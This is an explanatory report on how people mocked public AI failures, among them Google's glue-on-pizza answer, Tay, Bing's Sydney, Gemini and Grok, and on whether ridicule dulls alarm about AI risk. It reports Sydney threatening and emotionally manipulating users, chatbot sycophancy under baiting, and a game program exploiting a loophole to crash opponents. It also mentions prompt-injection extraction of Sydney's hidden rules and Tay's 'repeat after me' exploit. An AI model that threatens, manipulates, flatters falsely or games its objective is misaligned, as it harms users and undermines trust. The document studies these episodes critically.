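# Ridicule and memes as a response to AI failures, and whether they dull alarm

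## How an AI error becomes a joke: the case of glue on pizza

When an AI system fails in public, people often learn of it through a joke, such as a screenshot, a mocking headline, or a picture that others copy and alter. Observers disagree about how these jokes affect people's sense of danger. Some think ridicule hides a warning, others think it is itself a warning, and others think the jokes reveal little about what anyone believes.

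In May 2024, Google's search engine recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. The episode raises most of the issues in this dispute, and journalists followed it closely enough that it can be traced from beginning to end.

### From a Reddit thread to the top of Google Search

AI Overviews is a feature of Google Search that puts a few machine-written sentences above the usual list of links. Google had offered an opt-in version since May 2023, according to VentureBeat, and in mid-May 2024 it began making the feature the default for users in the United States. A large language model, which produces text by predicting likely words, writes the sentences using search results as well as its training. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from later that month, explains that the company tied the model to its ranking system so that the summaries should contain only information that top web results support.

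That design largely explains the glue. Someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". The summary listed ordinary reasons why cheese slides off, such as too much sauce, and suggested mixing some cheese into the sauce and letting the pizza cool. In the same list, it advised adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce for "more tackiness". Proof News, a site that tests AI tools, reported that an internet sleuth had traced the tip to a comment in a 2013 thread on the discussion site Reddit. The comment gave the same quantity and used the same odd word, "tackiness". Its writer also promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and named a favourite brand, both plain signs of a joke, but the summary left them out.

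A person wrote the glue advice as a joke, and eleven years later Google's software presented it as fact. Much of the commentary called the answer a "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's inventions, but the system had not invented it. Google made this point in its own defence, writing that its summaries generally go wrong by misreading a query or a nuance of language on the web. The company had an interest in that explanation, but it fits this case.

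Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, reports that one screenshot of the glue answer was posted on 22 May and got 106,000 likes within two days. Another post from the same day, which pointed to the Reddit comment, was viewed 3.2 million times. Many of the early mocking posts quoted a message from a few days before in which Steven Levy, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, called AI something powerful "that can't be shrugged off". People attached his sentence to nonsensical answers they had just got from Google, which made it a meme in the full sense of a joke format that people copy, alter and pass on.

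The press followed within a day or two. In the *Fortune* article *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, Morris (2024) wrote that AI could still get things so wrong that it bordered on the comical. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* opened with "Google looks stupid right now." 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* focused on the Reddit user's name and Google's yearly fee for Reddit's data. It also noted that people had joked when the two companies announced the deal that Reddit's posts would make Google's AI dumber, so the glue answer fit a joke that people were already making.

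For Business Insider's *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (2024), reporter Katie Notopoulos stirred two tablespoons of school glue into about half a cup of marinara sauce and baked the pizza for 12 minutes. When she opened the oven, the steam and fumes briefly frightened her because she did not know what hot glue gives off. She ate a few bites and found the pizza "kind of OK", and the cheese stayed on. Her article is comic almost throughout, but near the end she remarks that the same tool presumably also gives answers that are wrong in less obvious ways.

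Fake screenshots spread alongside the real answers. VentureBeat described users who edited screenshots to make Google look worse than its real results did. One image, in which the tool appeared to name two absurd gay characters from *Star Wars*, drew 3.7 million views, more than the glue post with the Reddit source. Know Your Meme considers it a likely parody. Other fakes concerned real dangers, including leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Google stated that these answers had never appeared, but by then some outlets had taken them for genuine. Know Your Meme presented the dog-in-a-hot-car screenshot as real, and Quartz reported that the tool had told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Proof News mentions an apparently faked screenshot that led to a correction in *The New York Times*. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reasonably explains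 that almost any screenshot seemed plausible once Google really was recommending a daily rock.

(The rocks were real. Platformer's writer reproduced that answer himself. It came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, by way of a geological software company's website that had republished the article.)

Google first defended itself by saying that people were typing "generally very uncommon queries". This was true of the question about how many rocks to eat, which practically nobody had asked Google before the screenshots spread, but not of the question that produced the glue answer. Platformer pointed out that asking how to get cheese to stick to pizza is a straightforward use of a search engine, and that the older Google had handled it without trouble. Search Engine Land added that 15% of searches are new by Google's own figure, so unusual queries are a good part of what its search engine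 has to handle. Google published no error rate. Its blog post reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful or obscene summaries rather than errors. On accuracy, Google said only that the summaries were on a par with its older "featured snippets", which lift an answer from a single web page, and it did not say how accurate those were.

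The Verge's *Google scrambles to manually remove weird AI answers in search* (2024) reported that Google staff were switching off summaries for particular searches as the memes appeared, which is why so many of the answers vanished soon after someone posted them. Google's own post described more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire, less reliance on forum posts where these could mislead, and tighter limits on health queries. By most accounts, Google also showed summaries less often. The marketing firm BrightEdge measured a fall from 84% of searches to 15%, but Google disputed the figure, saying it was based on an unrepresentative set of queries. Another estimate showed a drop from 27% to 11%. Errors persisted. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cites a later test that found the summaries accurate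 about 90% of the time.

In June, Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got a summary that again recommended glue. 9to5Google noted that this time the summary drew on news articles about the original mistake. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, relayed The Verge's finding that the cited source was the Business Insider article by the reporter who ate the pizza. She compared the loop to a prank of the 2000s, in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until Google returned it as the top result. Android Authority could not reproduce the summary but got a featured snippet, which uses no generative AI, with the advice "an eighth of a cup" (*Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again*, 2024). Only someone who knew the joke would type that query,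 so there was almost no practical risk. Still, the software had taken text mocking its error as advice, just as it had the original joke.

### Why people laughed

Three theories of humour, some old and some new, apply to different aspects of the case. Nobody tested them on the glue answer, and a theory of humour can be made to fit almost any joke after the fact, so this section uses them more to describe the joke than to prove why people found it funny.

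In incongruity theory, humour comes from a clash between what people expect and what they get. People use Google Search to settle questions. The summary had the neutral tone and tidy list of a recipe site, and it included the tip about glue among tips that a sensible cook might give. The posts that quoted Levy heightened the clash by putting a claim about the power of AI next to a recommendation to eat glue.

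According to superiority theory, usually traced to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, we laugh from the pleasure of finding ourselves better than someone else. Anyone could take that pleasure in the glue-on-pizza error. In Fast Company Middle East's *Google AI's hilariously bad answers aren't the big problem*, the technology editor Harry McCracken called the error wonderfully easy to understand, because the software had missed a joke that even the dimmest Reddit user would get. This comparison treats the program as a slow-witted person, and the laugh rather depends on that mistake. People laughed at the company too. Business Insider ran a headline about the chief executive of Perplexity, a rival AI search firm, laughing at Google's answers.

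The third theory, benign violation, comes from the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren, who hold that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. Putting glue in food breaks a rule that every child learns, but this was non-toxic school glue, readers were in no danger of following the advice, and nobody had been harmed. The Atlantic's *Google Is Playing a Dangerous Game With AI Search* (2024) similarly says that such failures "can be funny when they are harmless", but distinguishes them from failures on health questions.

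If, as this last theory holds, people must find a failure harmless before they can laugh at it, then laughter about glue on pizza does not show that the jokes made anyone less worried. People may have laughed because they were not worried to begin with. Counting likes cannot separate these two explanations. That would require a study comparing how people respond to the same failure with and without jokes.

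### Which errors travel

For a screenshot of an AI error to spread, the error must be short and absurd enough that a stranger sees it without looking anything up. It helps if nobody could get hurt. Shared errors are therefore a skewed sample of the errors a system makes, and an even more skewed sample of its answers. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* observed that nobody knew how many searches the tool had got right, because right answers are "less funny to share".

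On 19 May, three days before the glue posts, a user shared a summary that told people with a rattlesnake bite to apply ice or heat, put on a tourniquet, and cut the wound or try to suck out the venom. People should do none of these things. The stray phrase "especially not alcohol or aspirin" suggests that the software had presented a list of warnings as instructions. A frightened person might well follow the advice, since it resembles first aid from old films. In Know Your Meme's captures, the post had 406,000 views, while the glue post that named Reddit had 3.2 million.

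That gap is only suggestive, because the accounts had different followings and other posts from the same week don't fit the pattern. A summary claiming that President Andrew Johnson earned 14 degrees from the University of Wisconsin was absurd and harmless, but it got 335,000 views, fewer than the snake bite post. The fake about dogs in hot cars gave advice that would kill a dog, yet it got 51,000 likes in a day. It also included an invented Beatles song on the subject, and perhaps it spread because it was so plainly wrong that readers could feel sure nobody would follow the advice. This small amount of evidence suggests that absurdity affects how widely a post spreads more than harmlessness does.

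It is also uncertain how often the tool gave the rattlesnake advice. For a report carried by The Independent, Associated Press journalists asked AI Overviews about snake bites and showed the reply to a biology professor, Robert Espinoza, who called it "impressively thorough". The screenshot could still be genuine, because language models give varying answers to the same question and Google was changing the system that week. But people can easily doubt a dangerous error when it appears only sometimes and their feeds are full of fakes.

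Errors that are merely plausible are unlikely to become jokes. Proof News asked Google's AI what commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area costs and got an answer of about $50 a day, citing a chamber of commerce study. The study had estimated the wages people lose through time spent travelling, not the price of a train ticket. The reporter had to follow one link to a newspaper and another to the study to find this out. She wrote that such an error worried her far more than the glue, because people already know not to put glue on pizza. Fast Company Middle East describes an even duller example, an AI summary of how instant cameras work that contained no clear mistake but left out critical details. McCracken gave it a C-minus and predicted that it would never become a meme. Wrong answers about health seldom look funny either, and they came to wider notice through an investigation by *The Guardian*.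 In *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice*, Tangermann contrasted them with the earlier answers about rocks and glue.

AI companies know about the filter. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had heard that language model developers use the term "screenshot attacks" among themselves for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. This is hearsay, but it fits well with The Verge's report that staff were removing answers as memes appeared. If companies fix the most embarrassing errors first, the glue answer gets attention within days, while the commuting answer waits until a reader checks the source. Google maintained that it looks for changes that help whole groups of queries rather than fixing them one by one, though it could have been doing both in the same week.

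### Stupid or dangerous

People who told this story framed it in different ways, each settling what sort of problem the failure was, who was to blame and how serious it was. The incompetence frame presents an AI failure as proof that the system is stupid or useless, as in "Google looks stupid right now". The danger frame presents it as a sign that the system can cause serious harm, now or when it is more capable. The user who posted the rattlesnake advice used this frame when they wrote that AI content is "genuinely dangerous". Writers often used both frames at once. Quartz called AI Overviews the laughing stock of the internet and, a few sentences later, warned about its advice on snake bites.

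A warning shot is an AI failure that does little harm but shows a danger that could later do great harm. The glue answer was arguably a modest one. It exposed what Willison calls the gullibility of all large language models, their tendency to repeat whatever text reaches them. That tendency is more dangerous in a program that can spend money or send messages than in one that writes recipes. Silly answers may also lead to normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it so far. Each AI Overview at the time ended with a notice that generative AI is experimental. A user who had seen that notice under a hundred silly answers, and had come to no harm, might reasonably have stopped reading it before seeing a more dangerous answer, such as one about a snake.

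## Which failures were laughed at, by whom, and whether laughter was the main response

Google's glue answer offended almost nobody, but people also joked about four uglier failures. Microsoft's Tay praised Hitler, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, Google's Gemini drew Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniform, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Different people laughed each time, and they were not always laughing at the machine.

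### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. It wrote in the voice of a 19-year-old girl, captioned users' photographs and made memes. Within hours it was denying historical events and blaming ethnic groups for hiding the truth, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Digital Watch's *Not just bugs* reports that the company blamed a coordinated attack by extremists who understood how Tay learned from the people it talked to.

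Some of the first people to laugh had caused the failure. Users of the message board 4chan encouraged each other to corrupt the chatbot Tay, and some of its worst posts came from a "repeat after me" function that echoed whatever a user typed. Tay produced other posts with less prompting. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it gave an offensive, nonsensical answer with the rhythm of a joke, saying that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

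Onlookers laughed mostly at how quickly Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed. In a widely copied tweet, Gerry Mellor wrote that Tay had gone from calling humans "super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours, and added that he was "not at all concerned about the future of AI". His joke was also a warning, made seven years before ChatGPT became famous. Microsoft did not joke about the failure, and Peter Lee, a senior executive in its research arm, published an apology two days after the launch.

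Tay's echoed posts reveal little about what the bot had learned, and reporters often failed to separate them from its other posts. The independent researcher Gwern went further, calling Tay an "almost entirely fake-news narrative driven by the media and Twitter" in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*, a roundup from February 2023. That seems too strong, because the Gervais answer was not an echo and Microsoft treated the failure as real.

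### Sydney

Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to people on a waiting list in February 2023. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, soon got it to reveal its internal name, Sydney, with a prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its makers' instructions.

The joke that lasted came from a much more ordinary exchange, in which a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. It ended by telling the user "you have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing", with a smiley. Willison found the smileys "delightfully creepy". Gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists a work from 2026 titled *You Have Not Been a Good User*.

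Many of the other screenshots were both funny and menacing. After Marvin von Hagen tweeted the chatbot's hidden rules, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also claimed to have watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. Know Your Meme's *What's Up With Bing's New AI Chat* (2023) described the bot's reputation as that of an "unhinged proto-Skynet yandere chatbot". Skynet is the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, and a yandere is a stock character in Japanese comics whose love turns violent. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described users' stories as running "from hilarious to harrowing".

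Few people saw the individual posts compared with the most popular glue screenshots. Know Your Meme recorded over 600 upvotes in a day for a Reddit post by a user who had "accidentally put Bing into a depressive state" by telling it that it could not remember conversations. The webcam tweet got over 400 likes in a day, and von Hagen's tweet got over 4,000. The largest figures in that timeline are for a report of a security flaw, Liu's tweet about his prompt injection, which got over 13,000 likes and 2 million views in five days.

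Journalists and the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel brought the jokes to a wider public. *Fortune* ran a widely quoted headline, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023), on a story about a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and urged him to leave his wife. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote, in a deadpan sentence that Willison picked out, that Microsoft had declined further comment but "Bing itself agreed to comment". Kimmel gave much of a monologue to the subject. TheWrap's *Kimmel Jokes Bing’s Chatbot Is Authentically Human ‘Like a Drake Song’* reports that he called the whole idea crazy, horny and terrifying. He closed with "We got to the 'AI turns on humans' part very quickly", according to Uproxx's *Jimmy Kimmel Makes The Case That We Should All Be Terrified*.

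Roose was mocked too. Mowshowitz headed his account of the conversation "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". The joke treats the chatbot as a naive interviewee, and it has some basis, because Roose had asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and then kept pressing for darker answers. When he asked for the names of low-level employees on the project, the chatbot gave Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, whose first names are the ones cryptographers use for imaginary people in their examples.

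Others took the chatbot's behavior seriously, though some of them also laughed. A writer at The Verge laughed at "I have been a good Bing" but thought the product "a little dangerous" because it used emotional manipulation to deflect criticism. Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica, whom Willison quoted, called it "deeply unethical" to give "a superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company. Mowshowitz reported that people who had never worried about AI before were "now freaking out", and he reprinted Gwern's guess that Microsoft had rushed out a more powerful model without the usual safety training. In The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalled that his article had led to constant news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. He has some reason to rate his own article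 highly, but his examples reflect the mix of concern and amusement with which people responded to Sydney.

Microsoft's public statements were sober. The Verge's *Microsoft says talking to Bing for too long* reported the company's admission that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty a day, and many of them complained that this had spoiled the fun. The mood inside the company was apparently more cheerful. TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft’s Business* reported that Microsoft was celebrating because the Bing app had almost overtaken Google's in downloads one Saturday. One employee considered any writing about Bing "a win". Microsoft had long struggled to get people to notice its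 search engine, so it could tolerate some mockery.

### Gemini's images

In February 2024, three months before the glue answer, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew people of many races and both sexes even when this was historically inaccurate. It produced Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms, female popes and non-white American founding fathers. On 22 February, Google stopped the tool from drawing people. It didn't restore the feature until the end of August, at first only for paying users.

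Conservatives made many of the jokes. Frank Fleming, a writer for the satirical site The Babylon Bee, proposed a game in which players tried to get Gemini to draw a white man, and posted his failed attempts. Musk, whose company was selling a rival chatbot, wrote that the pictures had exposed Google's "racist, anti-civilizational programming". People soon shared Gemini's text answers too. The forecaster Nate Silver posted a screenshot in which Gemini declined to judge whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm.

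These jokes do not fit the incompetence frame neatly. People who laughed about the glue assumed that Google wanted its software to give good recipes. Fleming and Musk accused Google of bias, and their joke works best if the software was doing roughly what its makers wanted. Google's explanation lay somewhere between the two. Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of search, wrote that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range made no sense. A person could therefore laugh at Gemini without believing that AI is useless, and could even believe that the tool was effective and its maker powerful.

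Several groups, including Google, responded seriously. Some critics objected more to seeing people of colour in Nazi uniform than to the rewriting of history. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable".

### Grok

Musk promoted Grok as a rebellious alternative to more cautious chatbots, so people expected it to be outrageous and funny. Its makers had to explain its outrageous behavior three times in 2025.

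On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. One of those posts was about a baseball player's pay. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Musk had often promoted the claim himself, and the jokes were about him at least as much as the software. Sam Altman, head of the rival firm OpenAI, posted that he was sure xAI would soon give a full explanation, then imitated Grok by writing that the matter could only be understood "in the context of white genocide in South Africa".

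In July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", after the robot-suited Hitler whom players fight in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. The name was so absurd that headline writers could ridicule Grok just by repeating it. But many people in authority took the posts seriously. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned them as dangerous. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content, and a Polish minister announced that he would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI apologised for "horrific behavior". Digital Watch reports that its engineers returned Grok to an earlier version and that Musk dismissed the affair as a filtering failure. He also wrote on X that there was "never a dull moment on this platform", a strange remark from its owner and close to a joke.

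An article by Piper from the same year, listed in Gwern's directory, combines ridicule with a warning in its headline, which starts mockingly with Grok as "a Hitler Fan" and ends by calling the public lucky that Musk "Wasn't More Subtle". The reasoning is that people notice a crude bias but might miss a quieter one.

In the silliest episode, in November, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and found ways to rank him first in almost anything. Users then asked about feats that nobody would boast of, such as drinking urine, and Grok put him first there too. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it into saying "absurdly positive things about me", then called himself fat and stupid in coarser words. This is the clearest case in the four episodes of a company's head joking about his own product's failure. His response was also convenient for him, because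 hostile prompts explain the answers about drinking urine but explain much less well why Grok favoured its owner in the first place. It was harder for him to joke about himself in this way a few weeks later, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people.

### The gullible user and the worrier

In these episodes, people laughed mainly at the machine and the company that made it. Users seldom looked foolish, since hardly anyone had acted on what the systems wrote. Another set of jokes is about people who did act on what an AI system told them.

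For *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery* (2026), the Belgrade ethnographers Trifunović, Mandić and Baković gathered humorous material about AI errors from Facebook, Instagram, Google searches and popular lists of "AI fails" during 2024 and 2025. The lists had more than a hundred examples, but many were repeats and only about fifty were original. The researchers sorted the material into jokes about AI's mistakes, attempts to trick AI into making mistakes, and jokes about people who had relied on it.

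That last group includes a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and two newspapers, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, that printed a summer reading list with books that did not exist. It also includes two hikers in Canada who needed rescuing after they planned a route with ChatGPT. The AI's error in these cases may be dull or even invisible. A made-up court citation looks like a real one, and becomes funny only when a judge finds it in a lawyer's brief. Ridicule of the user can therefore spread news of plausible errors that would never have gone viral as screenshots. The Bosnian band Dubioza Kolektiv also ridiculed users in 2026 with its song "Yebiga", named after a mild version of a common curse. Global Voices' *Bosnian rock band Dubioza Kolektiv satirizes blind trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the song as an attack on people's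 dependence on AI and on the billionaires who gain power from it.

People who raise the alarm are also laughed at, though more gently in the examples here. Roose had a beer named after his chatbot admirer. One list in the Belgrade collection promised hilarious failures proving that we are safe, for now, from our robot overlords. It names nobody, but it mocks the idea that AI could take control, and therefore anyone who believes it. Warnings can also be dismissed without ridicule. The Belgrade researchers mention that the head of the 2025 AI summit in Paris dismissed apocalyptic risks as science fiction.

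A joke's effect depends on which of these it targets. A person who laughs at the lawyer may well become more careful with ChatGPT. Someone who laughs at the robot overlords has no reason to become more careful, and someone who laughs at Musk may just enjoy his embarrassment and learn nothing about AI.

### Baiting the chatbot

By 2026, collecting AI's mistakes was an established hobby. Reddit has forums for stupid AI answers, including GoogleAIGoneWild, and entertainment sites keep publishing lists of the best ones. In the examples from the Belgrade collection, ChatGPT mistook a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek for the *Mona Lisa*, a Google chatbot suggested petrol for a spicier spaghetti sauce, and image generators gave people three legs or six fingers. In China, people filmed themselves without special effects, in contorted poses with unexpected props, to imitate the way AI-made videos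 melt bodies and objects into each other.

The collectors are not strict about evidence. The Belgrade material includes the answer about depression and the Golden Gate Bridge, which Google had disowned. A humour site still listed it in January 2025, and a scholarly article took it from there as an example of what AI had done.

Many of the newer jokes depend on trick questions. A song about a drunkard by the Serbian singer Ana Bekuta contains the words "pa se napio" ("and then he got drunk"). A user shifted the spaces to make "pas Enapio" ("the dog Enapio") and asked ChatGPT what breed the dog was. It answered that Enapio was a mixed breed and that the singer had chosen the name for her own dog.

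In April 2026, VICE's *All the Times That AI Was Humiliated This Weekend* named the practice "ChatGPT baiting" and called it a "new and noble art". Its main practitioner was an X user called Husk. In one of his videos, he plays ChatGPT a "new song" that is just a couple of seconds of silence, and it compliments him on the catchy melody. In another, he gets it to agree that October, December and February are spelled with an X. The YouTuber Jonas Čeika claimed to have uploaded a series of fart noises as his own music and received praise for their "late-night, slightly eerie vibe". VICE repeats these stories without checking them.

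Users who baited Tay ten years earlier had done something similar, but to get obscenity rather than the flattery Husk wants. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them even when they don't deserve it sycophancy. We can learn little from a baited answer about how often a chatbot makes mistakes in normal use, since the user has built the whole conversation to get one. Such an answer does show how readily the model accepts a false premise. The VICE writer jokes about the end of the world and "machine gods" who will one day avenge their humiliation. He does not seem frightened, but he answers "Maybe" to his own question about whether AI will kill us all, and he does not claim that the pranks prove AI harmless.

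### Was laughter the dominant response?

It is hard to find anyone who has measured whether laughter was the main response to AI failures, though it is easy to get that impression. Sites like Know Your Meme look for jokes to document, and the Belgrade researchers searched for phrases such as "AI fails". The researchers' collection shows what kinds of jokes exist, but not what share of all the talk about AI they made up.

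Content analysis, in which researchers sort a sample of texts or videos by fixed categories, is the obvious method for finding out. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, applied it to easily accessible YouTube videos about AI that people had published in 2018, a year when public attention to the subject briefly peaked. They looked for how much threat to society each video attributed to AI and how much efficacy. In research on risk communication, efficacy usually means the belief that people can do something about a danger. Four frames emerged:

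- a high-threat frame;
- a high-efficacy frame, which the Belgrade researchers paraphrase as one of high benefit;
- a balanced frame;
- a no-threat frame, in which AI appears harmless.

The balanced and no-threat frames were the most common. Schwarz and Unselt concluded that these mostly positive or neutral stories did not deal adequately with the risks or with what society should do about them. The frames don't measure laughter, because a comic video about killer robots and an earnest one could both be classed as high-threat, and the no-threat frame could include both a corporate advertisement and a compilation of robots falling over. The videos are also older than Sydney, Gemini and Grok. The Belgrade researchers propose ridicule as a fifth frame but give no figure for how common it is.

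Newspaper studies have similar limits as evidence about laughter. Chuan, Tsai and Chou examined AI coverage in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. According to *Utopian or dystopian?*, they recorded topics such as ethics, business and science fiction, whether an article was positive or negative, and which risks and benefits it mentioned. Humour is not among the categories the paper lists. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of headlines from around the world, which found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative than positive. A study of that kind would probably count the "pushy pick-up artist" headline as negative, like a headline about job losses, although an editor plainly wrote it to amuse.

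These studies therefore neither confirm nor refute the impression that laughter was the dominant response, which is more convincing for some episodes than for others. The glue answer appears to have drawn far more jokes than any other kind of response. Sydney drew mockery and alarm in the same week, often from the same person. The response to MechaHitler included a court order and an apology, so it is hard to describe as mostly laughter, even if many people found the name funny.

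A proper count would draw its sample from all posts and articles about an episode, not just the popular ones, and would have to record tone and frame separately. Kimmel's monologue, for example, is a joke about Sydney, but his closing line about AI turning on humans is also a warning, so assigning the monologue to only one category would misclassify it.

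## The view that ridicule hides warnings

Some writers who worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, think that jokes about AI failures are harmful, or at least that the lack of alarm behind them is. They expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in systems too weak to succeed at it. They think people will laugh at those attempts and no longer see the behaviour as dangerous by the time a stronger system does the same thing.

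### A small child's threat

Gwern Branwen, who dismissed the story of Tay as mostly fake news, gives the fullest version of this view in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024). He is answering people who say that deception by language models is only a theory, and that they will care once a model tries it and fails. Some of them expect weak models to fail many times before a strong one succeeds. Gwern argues that a failed attempt would come from a system that is still bad at deceiving people, so it would look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", just as a small child coldly threatening to kill you is funny.

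Adults can laugh at the child because they know that genes and upbringing make nearly all children into normal, moral adults. If that were less reliable, the threats would be much less amusing. Gwern suspects that parents of children with severe developmental disorders, who may one day have to look after a large, strong man with the self-control of a three-year-old, find such stories chilling. People have good grounds to expect children to turn out well but, by implication, no comparable grounds for chatbots, so Sydney's inability to carry out its threats is no reason to find them reassuring.

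Gwern also argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observed fact. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the family inside, nobody calls that a warning shot. People can therefore disagree about what the event means, and one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug with an easy patch. People who are waiting for a warning shot are in effect promising to believe in a risk once something convinces them of it. People disagree about the near misses of the Cold War in the same way, with some concluding that nuclear war came close and others that it was never likely, since it didn't happen. Gwern connects this to normalization of deviance, which in his view is why the investigation of an exploded steel plant always finds so many earlier warnings.

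Sydney is his main example. He attributes the minor-bug attitude to Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, and says that Microsoft's patches never addressed the underlying problem. Meanwhile, people set Sydney's words to music and shared memes, until each new threat seemed like just another wacky thing Sydney had said. Articles, tweets and screenshots about Sydney, including the jokes, also became training text for later models, and by August 2024 users were getting Sydney-like replies from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. People could dismiss those replies by saying that the model had picked up the character from the web. That explanation may well be correct, but the threats would still be a problem if a more capable model picked up the same character.

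Gwern invented most of the people who laugh off danger in his essay. The one real person he quotes is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who posted "FREE SYDNEY" that August. But Andreessen had already argued publicly that fears of AI killing people were baseless, so the memes may not have changed his mind. Sydney also alarmed people in its first weeks. The jokes may have dulled that alarm, or it may have faded for other reasons while the jokes continued. Sydney's history fits both explanations equally well.

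### Cute failures before ChatGPT

The worry predates Sydney. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) wrote that some failures look so benign that casual observers would take them for cute behaviour. When a robot with a smiley face stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station, people compared it to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison obscured the more ordinary risk of a computer failing where people depend on it.

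This differs from the child's threat because people could enjoy the joke without thinking the robot weak. They laughed because the robot resembled a famous villain, and the joke hid a dull engineering problem. Another of Scott and Yampolskiy's examples is closer to the glue answer. When a user told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "Call me an ambulance", it began addressing the user as "ambulance". They classified each failure by the kind of harm involved and put this one under physical harm to an individual, presumably because a person who says those words may need an ambulance.

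Scott and Yampolskiy were more worried by failures that people find cute in the way that proud parents find a clever child cute. For instance, some programs cheat at games by finding loopholes in the rules. In one student project, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and one evolved to request moves so far away that its opponents crashed. That is funny but hardly inept, and someone who laughs at it may come away thinking that AI is cleverer than they had supposed. Scott and Yampolskiy did not measure any of these effects. Their remarks about cuteness take up only a couple of paragraphs in a long catalogue, so they are evidence that researchers had noticed the problem by 2019, but don't establish that it was real.

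### Blake Lemoine and the alarm raised too early

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told *The Washington Post* that LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. He said that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine who happened to know physics (*Fortune*, 2022). Google suspended him, then fired him in July. The company said that he had broken its data security rules and that his claims were "wholly unfounded" (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2022).

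Almost every prominent AI researcher who commented agreed with Google that Lemoine's chatbot was not sentient, and several were rude about it. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) collected their remarks. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claims "nonsense on stilts". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to the dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Other people made jokes. NextDraft's *AI Am Whatever You Think AI Am* said that one of its writer's teenagers had also seemed sentient that weekend, "but it was probably a false alarm". A blogger at Outside the Beltway thought that a childish writer who keeps talking about its rights sounded like a typical blog troll.

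Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, named a pattern after him. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI first, and raises it too early. Others dismiss it, correctly, because the technology of the day does not justify it. After that it is hard for anyone to raise the same alarm again, even when the technology has improved, because society has learned not to take it seriously. (The term has a second meaning. Envisioning's *Lemoine Effect*, a glossary entry, uses it for the habit of mistaking fluent text for a mind.)

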